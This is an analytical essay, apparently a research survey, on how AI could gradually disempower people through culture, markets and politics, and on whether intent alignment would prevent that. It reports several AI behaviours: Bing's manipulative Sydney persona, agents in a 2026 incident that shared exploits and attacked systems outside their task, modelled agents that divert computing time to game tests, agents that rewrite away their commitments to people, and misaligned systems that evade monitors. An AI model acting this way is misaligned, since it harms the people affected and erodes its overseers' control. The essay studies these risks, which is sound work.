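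*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is sceptical of much of the argument but accepts that, if machines did all the work, a group could adopt beliefs that were disastrous for its members without becoming less productive. AI systems could also keep repeating those beliefs after the last human believer had died.

According to Sahoo, AI can displace people from culture in three ways. It can produce stories and music more cheaply than people do, choose what everyone sees, and replace the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they believe. Sahoo thinks the third has the deepest effect.

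Sahoo's example of culture passing between machines is Sydney, a moody and manipulative persona that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 without anyone having programmed it. Journalists and users published their conversations with it, later models trained on text of that kind, and researchers found that they could easily get other companies' models to behave like Sydney. The pattern did spread from one AI to others, but people noticed the persona within days and Microsoft quickly restricted the chatbot, so the case is weak evidence that such patterns escape human control.

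The sceptical notes give a reason to think people would keep culture in line with their interests. As long as people have most of the money, they decide which culture to pay for. People exploited by AI will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are flourishing.

Sahoo replies that culture also shapes our idea of flourishing. A man who loses his job knows he has lost something, but if he gradually comes to prefer an AI companion to his friends, he may think his life has improved. People might therefore never feel the loss that would make them resist.

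This worry is serious but hard to test, because a lack of complaints would count as evidence for it. People do notice some cultural harms, as parents did when they campaigned to keep phones out of schools. Sahoo also writes that recommendation algorithms have already changed election results, but cites only a 2014 work, which is far too little evidence for that claim.

### How a loss in one system weakens the others

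In the post on shell games, Kulveit describes conversations in which his listeners answer a concern about one system by pointing to another. When he explains that automation could take away people's economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute the money. When he explains why the state might stop responding to citizens, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will prevent it. When he turns to culture, they suggest that the economy or the government will solve the problem. He finds each answer reasonable by itself. But all three systems would need people less at the same time, so the last one to change would have to make up for the loss of influence in the other two.

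Suppose the appliance maker's forty former buyers campaign for a tax on AI agents. The companies that sell the agents lobby against it, using money they earned by replacing workers like the buyers. The finance ministry hesitates because it now gets more revenue from those companies than from taxes on wages. The buyers try to win over the public, but most voters get their news from AI assistants that the same companies run. Even if the assistants are completely fair, the companies can afford a better campaign. If the tax fails, the companies will have even more money to spend on the next vote.

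Rich industries have always lobbied, but the new part of the argument is that the people opposing them would have no labour to withdraw. One loss need not lead to another, though, since a sudden rise in unemployment might also frighten a government into passing the tax.

### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička's August 2026 critique, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers and include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

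People can also act before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of extremely advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops. The reaction could even prevent the expected advance. He adds that workers whose living depends on the AI industry may defend it against those it has put out of work.

Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt only briefly and expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it. Duvenaud gives further reasons for expecting resistance to fail. Voters will elect politicians who promise to protect their jobs, but those politicians will find that they can't slow automation without their country falling behind others. Protest may also backfire. Governments tolerate it today partly because most people have to go to work and can't block roads all day. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population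 had nothing else to do, a government might decide that it had to restrict protest to survive. It would also have less reason to let people move freely, because it would no longer need them to get to work.

Wiblin saw a tension in the idea that people would lose their power just when they have more time and better tools for making trouble than ever before. Duvenaud replied that this is why governments would crack down. He may be right about some governments, but others might find it easier to give the protesters what they want.

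The historical cases support both sides. Britain sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the looms stayed in use. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the English revolts were often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently. He also accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest broke out.

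The screenwriters did better, winning limits on how studios could use AI at a time when the studios couldn't make films without writers. The same strike would have had far less effect if the studios hadn't needed them. So Jedlička is probably right that people will resist, and Duvenaud has good reasons to think they will lose if they start resisting too late. Sahoo's worry about culture matters most here, because people who don't feel a loss have no reason to resist early.

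Jedlička's other strong point is that countries differ. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger job protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. A worldwide and permanent loss of influence would have to happen under all these systems. If people kept control in even one large region, they might help others regain it. But that region would face the same choice as the stricter countries in Critch's story, which had to loosen their rules or watch the automated companies grow rich elsewhere.

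## Why competition can select against AI systems that share with people

The strict countries in Critch's story fall behind because automated companies grow faster elsewhere. To see how much a difference in growth can matter, suppose AI systems run every firm in an economy. All the firms produce the same amount, and each gives its own fixed fraction to people and reinvests the rest. At the end of each round, new firms replace all the old ones. A firm that reinvests twice as much as another leaves twice as many successors, and they give people the same fraction it did.

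At the start, 99 firms in 100 give away half of what they make, and one gives away nothing. The odds that a random firm shares with people are therefore 99 to 1. A sharing firm reinvests half as much as the firm that keeps everything, so the odds halve every round. They are about 1.5 to 1 after six rounds and 0.77 to 1 after seven, when sharing firms have become a minority of 44 per cent. If the sharing firms give away a fraction $g$, the odds after $n$ rounds are

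$$99 \times (1-g)^n,$$

and the sharing firms lose their majority when this number falls below 1. If they give away only 5 per cent, the odds shrink by a factor of 0.95 each round, and it takes 90 rounds.

A smaller gift lasts longer, but people don't end up with much more. Total output is the same in every round, so we can measure what people receive in rounds of output. In total, they get about 3.6 rounds' worth if the firms give half, and about 4.5 if the firms give 5 per cent.

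How soon this would happen depends on the length of a round. If firms last ten years, 90 rounds take nine centuries. Software agents that copied themselves every week would complete 90 rounds in under two years.

The example leaves out most of what determines which firms grow. A firm in the example gets nothing in return for sharing, but most of what firms pay people today is wages, and a firm that stops paying wages loses its workers. So the example describes an economy in which people have already lost their implicit influence. The example also has no government. If a law made every firm hand over half its output, including the firm that had kept everything, the odds would stay at 99 to 1, because a firm falls behind only if it gives more than its rivals do.

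Nobody in the example chooses which firms expand, either. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) object to Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours selfish AI. They argue that people decide which AI systems to copy and can select for docility and obedience, much as people did when domesticating animals. They therefore doubt that even a ruthless market would favour selfish systems, although they agree that systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

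This is a good reason to doubt that companies would go on buying agents that deceive them, but it gives less reason to expect them to favor AI systems that share with people. The appliance maker wants a purchasing agent that obeys it. It has no reason to prefer a steel supplier whose systems give half their output to strangers, and it will probably avoid that supplier if giving the output away raises the price of steel.

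### When buyers can't see inside the machines

Economists would expect prices to help determine which AI systems spread. Ely and Szentes (2024) worked out when prices are enough in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the earliest formal model of this problem discussed here. In their economy, people own the firms and the electricity, and machines make both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine's software sets how many copies of itself the machine makes before it makes anything for people. The ideal number is one, which replaces the hardware that production uses up. A machine that makes 1.01 copies because of a small coding error leaves slightly less for people, and its descendants multiply.

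If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can solve the problem. A machine that copies itself too often has a market price of zero, so a firm that owns one has little reason to buy electricity for it. With less electricity, the machine makes fewer copies, and its line dies out.

If buyers can judge a machine only by a slightly noisy measure of how many copies it made, a machine that makes a few too many looks almost the same as a good one. As the excess gets smaller, the penalty from lower prices shrinks faster than the advantage in reproduction, so a small enough excess always gives the machine a net advantage. Ely and Szentes prove that in the only stable outcome, machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing. This holds however precise the measure is, as long as it isn't perfect.

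People in this model can unplug any machine at any time, but they don't, because each firm decides how much electricity to use based only on prices, and the model has no government or consumer movement to consider anything else. Real consumers would notice goods becoming scarce long before the goods ran out. The proof is therefore better evidence of which way small errors push an economy than of where the economy would end up.

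### Farms that police one another

If buyers can't make AI systems behave well, perhaps other AI systems can. Chassang (2026) tested this in *Interactive Alignment* with a game in which AI agents run 100 farms. Half grow barley and half grow hops, and each farm has to trade with one of the other kind to make beer. An OpenAI language model makes every decision. It follows the farm's constitution, a written list of up to ten principles that is also the farm's only memory.

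A round has four steps:

1. Each farm chooses between two kinds of seed, whose yields it has to learn from experience.
2. A barley farm meets a random hops farm. Each sees what the other's constitution says about sharing and trading, and either can refuse to trade.
3. Each farm decides how much of its beer to give to humans. It invests the rest in expansion.
4. Each agent revises its constitution.

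In each round 40 farms die, and the survivors compete for the vacant places. A farm's chance of winning a place is proportional to its investment, and the new farm inherits the winner's constitution.

Commitments to people can fade when the agents revise their constitutions. Each farm has a one-in-four chance of having to replace a principle with a new one based only on its latest results. Every agent then edits its whole constitution, under instructions to keep what is there and add what it has learned. Nobody tells the agents to stop sharing, but a farm may replace its promise to people with a note about which seeds grow best.

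Chassang compared four starting constitutions, running each ten times for 100 rounds. The altruist promises humans at least half its beer and trades with anyone. The first-order enforcer makes the same promise but trades only with partners who commit to giving at least 40 per cent. The recursive enforcer also requires its partners to be selective about their own partners and to have a rule like this one.

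The pragmatic enforcer gives half its beer if its partner has committed to sharing and 30 per cent otherwise. If farms as a whole gave humans more than 40 per cent in the previous round, it applies all its trading rules. If they gave less, it requires only that a partner give something.

| Starting constitution | Beer given to humans over 100 rounds | Share of all beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
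| Altruist | 2,371 | 13.9% | 99% |
| First-order enforcer | 3,412 | 21.6% | 92% |
| Recursive enforcer | 3,472 | 26.7% | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 4,334 | 33.0% | 77% |

The altruists' generosity disappeared fastest. Recursive enforcers gave away a larger share of their beer than first-order enforcers, but they refused so many trades that there was less beer to share, so humans received about the same amount. Pragmatic enforcers gave humans about a quarter more. With only ten runs each, this difference is at the usual threshold of statistical significance, but Chassang found a similar pattern with two other language models.

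Sharing with humans declined in every population, whatever constitution it began with. In the last 20 rounds, humans got only about 6 per cent of the beer from the populations that began as altruists, first-order enforcers or recursive enforcers. The pragmatic enforcers gave more throughout. Many constitutions still mentioned humans at the end, but in weaker or more conditional terms.

Chassang uses two ideas from evolutionary game theory to explain these results. A population is deterministically stable if it recovers from one small invasion by a different type, assuming the population is so large that luck plays no part. Altruists fail this test because selfish farms trade with them freely and invest more.

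First-order enforcers fail because nobody checks whom they trade with. A farm that still shares with people can therefore drop its rule about partners and lose nothing. Such farms can become common, and then selfish farms have someone to trade with. A further rule against lenient partners has the same problem, since nobody checks whether farms enforce it. Recursive enforcement solves this problem because a farm that drops any part of the rule loses its trading partners. Chassang proves that a population of recursive enforcers is deterministically stable.

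The recursive enforcers in the experiment still collapsed. Real populations are finite and mutations keep occurring, so we also need to know which states a population spends most of its time in over a very long period when mutations are rare but never stop. These states are called stochastically stable.

Suppose recursive enforcers give humans half their beer, and a fraction $u$ of farms are selfish. The enforcers refuse to deal with selfish farms, so each kind of farm can trade only with its own. An enforcer finds a partner with probability $1-u$ and invests half its beer, while a selfish farm finds one with probability $u$ and invests everything. The enforcers grow faster only if

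$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-u) > u,$$

which means that fewer than a third of the farms are selfish. A run of bad luck that turns a third of the enforcers selfish is enough to tip the population. To tip it back, luck has to turn two-thirds of the selfish farms into enforcers. By Chassang's formula, a population of just ten farms would spend only about 0.2 per cent of its time under the enforcers, even if mutations in both directions were equally likely. Larger populations do worse.

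Pragmatic enforcers avoid this trap by setting their principles aside when they are losing. In the mathematical version, they trade with everyone and give humans nothing while they are a minority, so selfish farms can't outgrow them. They start enforcing and sharing again once they are a large enough majority. Chassang proves that, under suitable thresholds, a population of pragmatic and selfish farms spends at least half its time entirely pragmatic, though people could still get nothing for long periods.

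The proof also assumes that a selfish farm is as likely to become pragmatic as a pragmatic farm is to become selfish. But in the experiment there were many ways to weaken a principle and few ways to restore it, which may be why even the pragmatic farms declined.

Some of that decline came from the experiment's design. Chassang chose high rates of death and rewriting to save money on simulations, so 100 rounds don't correspond to any particular number of years. The forced rewriting also guaranteed some erosion, so the experiment can't show how often agents would abandon their principles if left alone. It is more useful for comparing constitutions under the same pressure.

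Keeping AI systems sharing with people is also harder than keeping people honest with one another. Cooperation among people can help their group outgrow its rivals, but giving beer to people doesn't help the farms grow. Even a population made up entirely of farms that share therefore grows more slowly than it would if none of them did.

Agents also can't discipline one another through boycotts if a few integrated producers make everything, as Chassang acknowledges, because a company that grows its own barley and hops doesn't need to buy them. For a boycott to work, an agent must also know which principles its partner really follows. Publishing a constitution is easy, but proving that a system applies it to every decision is much harder.

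Chassang sees early signs of similar dynamics in a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents shared exploits on an improvised message board, and some adopted goals they found there. One noted that its peers were already attacking systems outside its task and decided to continue. Another called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused. Ideas spread between the agents, but the agents did not make full copies of themselves. Because they were also breaking the limits of their task, the incident is poor evidence about systems that follow instructions.

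### What people can still bargain with

Chassang leaves people no control over the farms, so they can only hope that the farms keep giving. In practice, people would have some bargaining power for as long as AI systems needed their work or had reason to avoid their resistance. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) calculates how much they would need.

In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. People receive a share $x$, and their wellbeing is $1-e^{-sx}$, where $s$ measures how much they can do with what they have. Before AI, people held all the resources and $s$ was 1, so their baseline wellbeing was about 0.63. If AI then triples what people can do with the same resources, raising $s$ to 3, they need only a third of the resources to be as well off as before.

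Whether an AI that cares nothing for people will give them a third of the resources depends on its independence, $\theta$, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without them. If it keeps all the resources and loses people's cooperation, it produces $\theta$. If it gives people a share $x$ and they cooperate, it produces $1-x$. So it will never give them more than $1-\theta$, which is less than a third if $\theta$ is above two thirds.

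People also need some minimum share, $\bar{x}$, to keep working and to maintain the institutions and infrastructure that the AI uses. Mohseni sets this at 5 per cent in the illustrations. Writing $x_h$ for the share that restores people's old standard of living, exchange can leave both sides better off only if

$$\theta < 1-\max(\bar{x},x_h).$$

With these numbers the limit is two-thirds. If the AI could do half its work without people, any share between a third and a half would benefit both sides. If it could do 80 per cent, it would give people at most a fifth. Their wellbeing would then be about 0.45, or 71 per cent of what it was before AI. The condition doesn't depend on the AI's overall capability, because a more capable AI gains more from people's help but also produces more without them.

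Under Mohseni's condition, people's contribution in this example has to be worth more than a third of the AI's output, or they end up worse off than before. Economists are probably right that comparative advantage will always leave people something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee that their contribution will be worth that much.

People who are useful to the AI can also lose out, because it may have more bargaining power than they do. If it has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives people only the 5 per cent that keeps them working, unless they could do better by refusing. Their wellbeing then falls to about 0.14, less than a quarter of what it was. In Mohseni's illustrative scenario, the AI's bargaining power grows with its independence, and people fall below their baseline when $\theta$ is only about 0.34.

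Many workers would be in a weak position even if the AI needed them a great deal. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A small group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the supply of chips, can keep its bargaining power for much longer. In an example Mohseni computes, an elite of 5 per cent stays above its baseline until the AI can do 92 per cent of its work alone, while everyone else needs the AI's goodwill far earlier. The gap depends on assuming that everyone else bargains from a weaker position and would lose more in a conflict.

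People's other source of leverage is the damage they can do. At 80 per cent independence, the AI would still agree to give people the third they need if refusing would lead them to destroy more than about 13 per cent of its full output. For a completely independent AI, the threatened damage would have to exceed a third. As AI grows more capable, the same strike or sabotage destroys a smaller fraction of what it produces, so this leverage fades unless people's ability to cause damage grows as fast.

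When both kinds of leverage are gone, people depend on the AI's goodwill. An AI that didn't need them might leave them alone, and Mohseni accepts that they would then keep what they had. But it could hurt them without hostility, by outbidding them for land and energy. An AI whose demand for resources has no limit will leave people enough only if it cares about almost nothing else, while one whose goals are easy to satisfy needs much less goodwill to do so.

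Goodwill also has to survive competition among AI systems, which brings back the reinvestment example. Suppose goodwilled systems leave people a third of their resources, and misaligned ones leave nothing and spread faster. Monitors catch a misaligned system with probability $q$ and take away a fraction $\sigma$ of what it holds. It outgrows the others if the expected penalty is smaller than the gift it avoids:

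$$\sigma q < x_a,$$

where $x_a$ is the share that goodwilled systems leave to people. If monitors take half of a misaligned system's resources and catch 60 per cent of offenders, the expected penalty is 30 per cent, and misaligned systems spread. If they catch 80 per cent, the penalty is 40 per cent, and misaligned systems die out.

Monitoring is less effective if the monitors come from the same population as the AIs they watch, because misaligned monitors don't report anyone. With the 80 per cent detection rate, monitoring works while fewer than one AI in six is misaligned. Above that level, too few honest monitors remain and the misaligned systems take over.

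The condition suggests that modest sharing is much easier to protect. If firms give away 5 per cent, their rivals need to face an expected penalty of only 5 per cent, such as a one-in-ten chance of losing half their resources. But Mohseni's offenders give people nothing, which should make them fairly easy to spot. Ely and Szentes's proof suggests a harder case, in which a system gives slightly less than it should and monitors can't distinguish it from one that gives the full amount.

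Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that AI will become independent of people as it gets more capable. New kinds of human work could keep $\theta$ below the limit. American horses show what can happen when the assumption holds. Most of them disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them.

### How far prices restrain AI agents

For now, AI agents work for firms that want profits. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a study from the Bank for International Settlements, Pinter (2026) examines how far the pursuit of profit restrains agents that also have other goals.

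In Pinter's model, each firm gives its computing capacity to an agent that values both the firm's profit and a score the owners don't care about. For example, a software agent might spend computing time on passing tests without producing working software. The owners know what the agent values but can't control how it divides its computing time.

Falling wages limit how much computing power the agents divert. When agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful work for engineers, and engineers' pay falls. With useful computing scarcer and engineers cheaper to hire, an extra hour of that computing earns more profit. Because the agents care somewhat about profit, they return some capacity to useful work. An agent that cares little enough about its score may divert nothing, provided it doesn't expect others to divert much.

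The restraint weakens if diversion can cause a disaster that hits every firm, such as an attack that spreads through shared systems. A disaster would wipe out profits, but the agent would already have its score. The more likely it thinks a disaster is, the less reason it has to do useful work. So if agents expect others to divert a lot, they divert a lot themselves, which makes the expectation come true.

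Pinter gives an example in which agents could divert about 3, 35 or 87 per cent of capacity, depending only on what they expect. The middle outcome is unstable, because a small error in expectations pushes the economy towards one of the others. The example assumes that a disaster would destroy 99 per cent of output, so it shows that prices can fail but not that they are likely to.

To get more realistic numbers, Pinter asked four AI models to estimate the key quantities for 10,000 imaginary software firms over one year. Their central estimates imply that agents would divert between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of capacity, and the risk of disaster adds almost nothing to this. The result mostly restates the models' guesses, since they supplied the low rate of diversion. Some of their pessimistic scenarios put the chance of disaster at 68 or 83 per cent.

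Firms may also buy too much AI. Each firm ignores how its purchases push up wages and add to the shared risk, so in Pinter's basic model everyone would gain if all firms cut back a little together. The conclusion can reverse with several industries. In one example, more AI in one industry makes another industry's products scarcer and more valuable, which draws the agents there back to useful work.

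Pinter's study addresses displacement most directly when it compares economies with different degrees of automation. AI capacity stays the same, but the proportion of tasks that require people falls from 65 to 55 per cent. Output rises by about 5 per cent. The share of capacity that agents divert from what their owners want falls from 11.4 to 6.6 per cent, because useful work pays better. Wages still fall by about 11 per cent.

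### Obedient systems and their owners

Most of these models depend on AI systems doing something their owners didn't ask for. Pinter's agents pursue a score that is useless to the firm. Mohseni's AI acts as if it had goals, which may differ from people's. Chassang's agents rewrite their own principles and are accountable to no one. The machines in Ely and Szentes's model have no goals, but a coding error makes them copy themselves too often.

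If the systems are perfectly obedient, two of the dangers go away. Pinter's agents no longer divert anything. Ely and Szentes also analyse an economy in which firms themselves decide how much to spend on new machines, and there competition produces as many consumer goods as possible. But consumers in that economy live on income from owning firms and electricity, and none of them needs a job, so the result doesn't show that people who own neither would be provided for.

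Mohseni's bargaining problem remains, but people now bargain with whoever controls the AI. If the owners could produce 80 per cent as much without everyone else, self-interest would lead them to give everyone else at most a fifth of the resources. Anything more would depend on how much the owners cared about other people, or on a government that could make them share. This is power concentration, because the owners keep their influence.

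The pressure Chassang describes can also affect owners. An obedient farm would never cross out its promise to people, but its owner might do so after losing a few places to a less generous neighbour. Chassang compares the farms' revisions to companies gradually weakening their public commitments when success depends on profit and growth.

The reinvestment example doesn't depend on any AI system disobeying its owners. If the appliance maker's owners tell its systems to spend 5 per cent of output on pensions for the forty former buyers, and a rival's owners tell theirs to reinvest everything, the rival still grows faster when both sets of systems obey.

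Human owners put one limit on this reinvestment, because they eventually want to spend their profits. But if other automated companies own the rival's shares and follow standing instructions to reinvest, there may be no person in the chain of ownership who ever asks for a dividend.

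## Whether intent alignment would prevent displacement

The owners who told their systems to reinvest everything could ask them where that instruction will lead. An intent-aligned system would answer honestly and then do whatever the owners decided. Some alignment researchers therefore think that solving intent alignment would also solve most of the displacement problem. Others think the owners would dislike the answer but keep reinvesting because their rivals were.

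In 2021, Critch and Christiano debated whether intent alignment would prevent displacement in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Other researchers resumed the debate in 2025, after *Gradual Disempowerment* came out.

### The chief executive that stops asking

Critch imagines that a company's board appoints a highly aligned AI as chief executive. At first, the AI explains its plans at regular check-ins, the directors correct it where it has misjudged their wishes, and its later decisions suit them better. But the meetings slow the company down, and competitors are cutting theirs back, so the directors tell the AI to decide more by itself. It may warn them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead because "done is better than perfect".

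The AI has given honest advice and obeyed a clear instruction. Directors across the industry have the same conversation, and each wishes the others would stop. Critch calls this a failure of bargaining between the boards and mentions competition law as one obstacle to a deal.

We can write the problem as a game in which the appliance maker and its rival each decide whether to keep their check-ins. The numbers show how well each board thinks it does in a quarter, with the appliance maker's first.

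| | Rival keeps checks | Rival drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| Appliance maker keeps checks | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Appliance maker drops checks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival keeps its checks, the appliance maker gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If the rival drops its checks, the appliance maker gets 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping them. It does better without checks either way, and so does the rival. Both therefore drop their checks and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

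Suppose each board has a perfectly honest adviser. The adviser correctly tells the board that both firms would gain if both kept their checks, but that its own firm will gain by dropping them whatever the other firm does. This advice doesn't change any number in the table, so it doesn't change the result if the boards choose only once and can't bind themselves.

Real boards choose again every quarter. Suppose each keeps its checks for as long as the other does, and drops them for good if the other ever drops them. Let $\delta$ be the value a board puts on next quarter's results relative to this quarter's. Keeping checks pays 3 in every quarter. Dropping them pays 4 once and 2 from then on, so keeping them is at least as good if

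$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 4+\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which means that $\delta$ has to be at least one half.

$\delta$ can fall below that threshold even though few boards care twice as much about this quarter as the next, because it also accounts for the chance that the contest ends. A board that values next quarter at 98 per cent of this one, but sees an even chance that one of the firms will have collapsed by then, has a $\delta$ of only 0.49. Secrecy also raises the threshold. If the rival needs a year to notice that the appliance maker has dropped its checks, the appliance maker collects 4 a quarter for four quarters, and $\delta$ has to be at least 0.84 to deter it.

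Even above the threshold, the boards may not cooperate. If each expects the other to drop its checks, both will drop them, however patient they are. Honest advisers could help by giving each board good reason to expect the other to cooperate. Tom Davidson, who makes the sceptical case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks the heads of the leading AI companies and states are very likely playing a repeated game of this kind. There are few such leaders, and they would have AI to help them reach a deal.

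### What the boards lose by dropping their checks

Christiano's objection applies to the 2s in the table. He asks why a firm aligned with its shareholders would end up producing something none of them wants. Such a firm can automate everything, trade with other automated firms at full speed, and still pay the proceeds to its owners. Competition forces the firm to be productive, but it doesn't determine what the owners do with what it produces. If food or oxygen ran short, an aligned system would work as hard to secure them as it does to build factories. Christiano also expects that an aligned chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading.

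To see how this changes the game, we can split the payoffs into parts. Being faster than the rival adds 2, being slower subtracts 2, and running the firm without checks subtracts an amount $c$, which is 1 here because the AI makes some decisions that the directors would have corrected. If the AI understood the directors well enough, $c$ would be zero. Both boards would then drop their checks and still get 3 each, giving up nothing they cared about except their meetings.

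*Who's in Charge?* supports a similar distinction for individuals. It doesn't count deferring to an AI as disempowerment in itself, and much depends on whether deferring distorts someone's picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own.

Christiano concludes that Critch's AI chief executive is misaligned. It keeps its board happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what the board really wants, and he considers this a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

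Critch replies that alignment comes in degrees, and that treating "nearly perfect" as "perfect" is unsafe. He notes that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is far from 1. If each decision preserved 99.99 per cent of what a company's directors cared about, and the losses compounded, only about 37 per cent would remain after 10,000 decisions. An automated company might make that many in a day. But the losses compound only if nobody corrects them, and a system that is trying to serve its directors has a reason to look for its own mistakes. Critch doubts that this would reliably bring a nearly aligned system back towards what people want.

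If alignment comes in degrees, improving it has an odd effect on the game. Suppose better training cuts $c$ from 1 to 0.2. The boards now get 2.8 each when both drop their checks, so they have much less to lose. But they also find it harder to keep their checks, because the threat of losing 0.2 a quarter hardly deters anyone. The general condition is

$$\delta \ge 1-\frac{c}{2},$$

so the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If $c$ is above 2, on the other hand, each board keeps its checks whatever its rival does, because an unchecked AI would cost it more than the rival's speed. The boards therefore face a dilemma only when their AI is good enough to tempt them and not good enough to be harmless.

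Davidson thinks the threat as a whole is most distinctive when AI is persistently a little misaligned but doesn't seek power. Like the commenter on *What failure looks like*, he doubts that this state would last, because companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. But he allows that it might last if the systems do what earns them a good rating and neither help with alignment nor obstruct it.

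### Copying the strategy of an unaligned AI

Christiano has a more general reason for thinking that people with aligned AI can keep their influence. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) supposes that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much. They can gather money, computing power and allies now and decide later what they want the influence for.

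Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls the rest. People could divide themselves into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI, and have their own AI systems copy what it does. Together, the groups should expect to end up with about 99 per cent of the influence.

This is also an answer to the reinvestment example, in which generous firms lost ground to a firm that gave nothing away. People's systems could reinvest nearly everything too, and pay out later. Christiano thinks people would lose very little influence by consuming the little they need in the meantime. If everyone saves 99 per cent of their income on average and you save 95, he estimates that your share of the world will fall by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If growth compounds steadily, the loss is even smaller, at about 30 per cent. He adds that taxes usually move far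 more than that from high savers to low savers.

Critch agrees that supporting people would take almost no resources in the long run, but he worries about the early years. He imagines two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture in one of them comes to value efficiency above everything else, which makes that culture slightly more productive. The other culture copies the subculture to keep up. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders, and by the time they want to stop, they no longer can.

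Christiano asks why people who want power for its own sake would outgrow people who want human flourishing but invest just as hard. Critch answers that groups with a single simple aim may cooperate more easily, an idea he takes from the computer engineer Wei Dai. For example, two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but two monopolies that served their shareholders could make the same deal. Christiano also notes that an American firm that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would fall behind, however much they all valued production. Christiano's argument is stronger, since Critch does not fully explain where the efficient subculture's advantage comes from.

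Strategy-stealing has demanding conditions of its own, however:

- People need to start with most of the resources.
- Their AI has to be as good as an unaligned AI at judging which resources will matter.
- They have to stay alive and avoid manipulation while they wait.
- They have to put a similar share of what they own into gaining influence. If the AI with 1 per cent of resources invests all of it, and everyone else invests a tenth of theirs, the AI ends up with about 9 per cent of the influence.
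- The influence must still be useful when they finally decide what to do with it. Dai points out that people could capture their full share and still miss most of what they want, if some choices can't wait.

Dai also sees a conflict between obeying people and competing on their behalf. People make mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than an unaligned AI without that restriction. Christiano answers that an owner could give the AI a broader instruction than "start a car company", such as to make money and ensure that she stays in control of the company and its profits.

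In the same discussion, he concedes that he is particularly worried that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". Such people may have turned down a perfectly aligned alternative.

### Advice and agreements

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy made a similar complaint to Christiano's in the 2021 discussion. She sees an ordinary alignment failure in Critch's stories, because the systems in them don't serve their own users. She accepts that AIs with different owners could harm one another's interests even when each serves its owner well. But she suggests that people could ask their aligned AI to solve that problem by designing AI that cooperates.

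Kosoy adds that uncooperative systems would have a reason to change themselves. Suppose the appliance maker's AI commits to keeping the checks only if the rival's AI has made the same commitment. If the rival hasn't, the appliance maker drops its checks and does as well as it would have without the commitment. If the rival has, the table shows that both get 3 instead of 2. The appliance maker loses nothing by committing, so even a small chance that the rival has done the same is reason enough. However, each AI must be able to verify what the other has committed to, which may be the hardest part.

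Governments could also impose a deal on the companies. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out in the same thread that the United States had a GDP above $20 trillion and China above $14 trillion, so a handful of governments could regulate nearly everyone who mattered. They could bear large costs and still stay ahead of smaller powers. Honest AI would warn them that an unregulated race could kill them along with everybody else. Shulman expects them to act out of self-interest, as they have in avoiding nuclear war, and to do better than they have on climate change. He thinks reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk.

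Critch was less confident. He put at least a 10 per cent chance on two or more cultures racing to the bottom this century until humanity died out, and no more than about 3 per cent on a takeover by a single system. Shulman thought it possible, though unlikely, that the United States and China would knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers.

Another reader described a war in which everyone's AI is honest but bad at bargaining. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats in good faith, leaders agree, and something triggers them. Intent-aligned AI could still lead to such a war, because intent alignment doesn't guarantee competence. Shulman replied that if AI were powerful enough for leaders to trust it with nuclear weapons, he would expect it to forecast such a disaster reasonably well.

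Davidson's argument works best when the warning is about death. It is easier to ignore a warning that people will live comfortably but matter less in fifty years, and he accepts that AI advisers may do less to prevent this kind of loss.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doesn't think people would need to coordinate to prevent displacement. In his comments on the gradual disempowerment paper, he argues that shareholders, directors and ministers all want to keep their own power. He expects them to ask their AI how a proposed change would affect that power, and to reject changes that would leave them with none. He finds it hard to believe that very powerful people wouldn't ask for advice until the organisations they run had already deceived them.

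One of the paper's co-authors writes in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post about the paper, that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve important collective problems. The co-author isn't certain, and thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. For example, several small states in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a treaty. They might also race to be the first to commit to threats, or the weaker ones might refuse any complicated deal for fear that it would eventually strip them of power.

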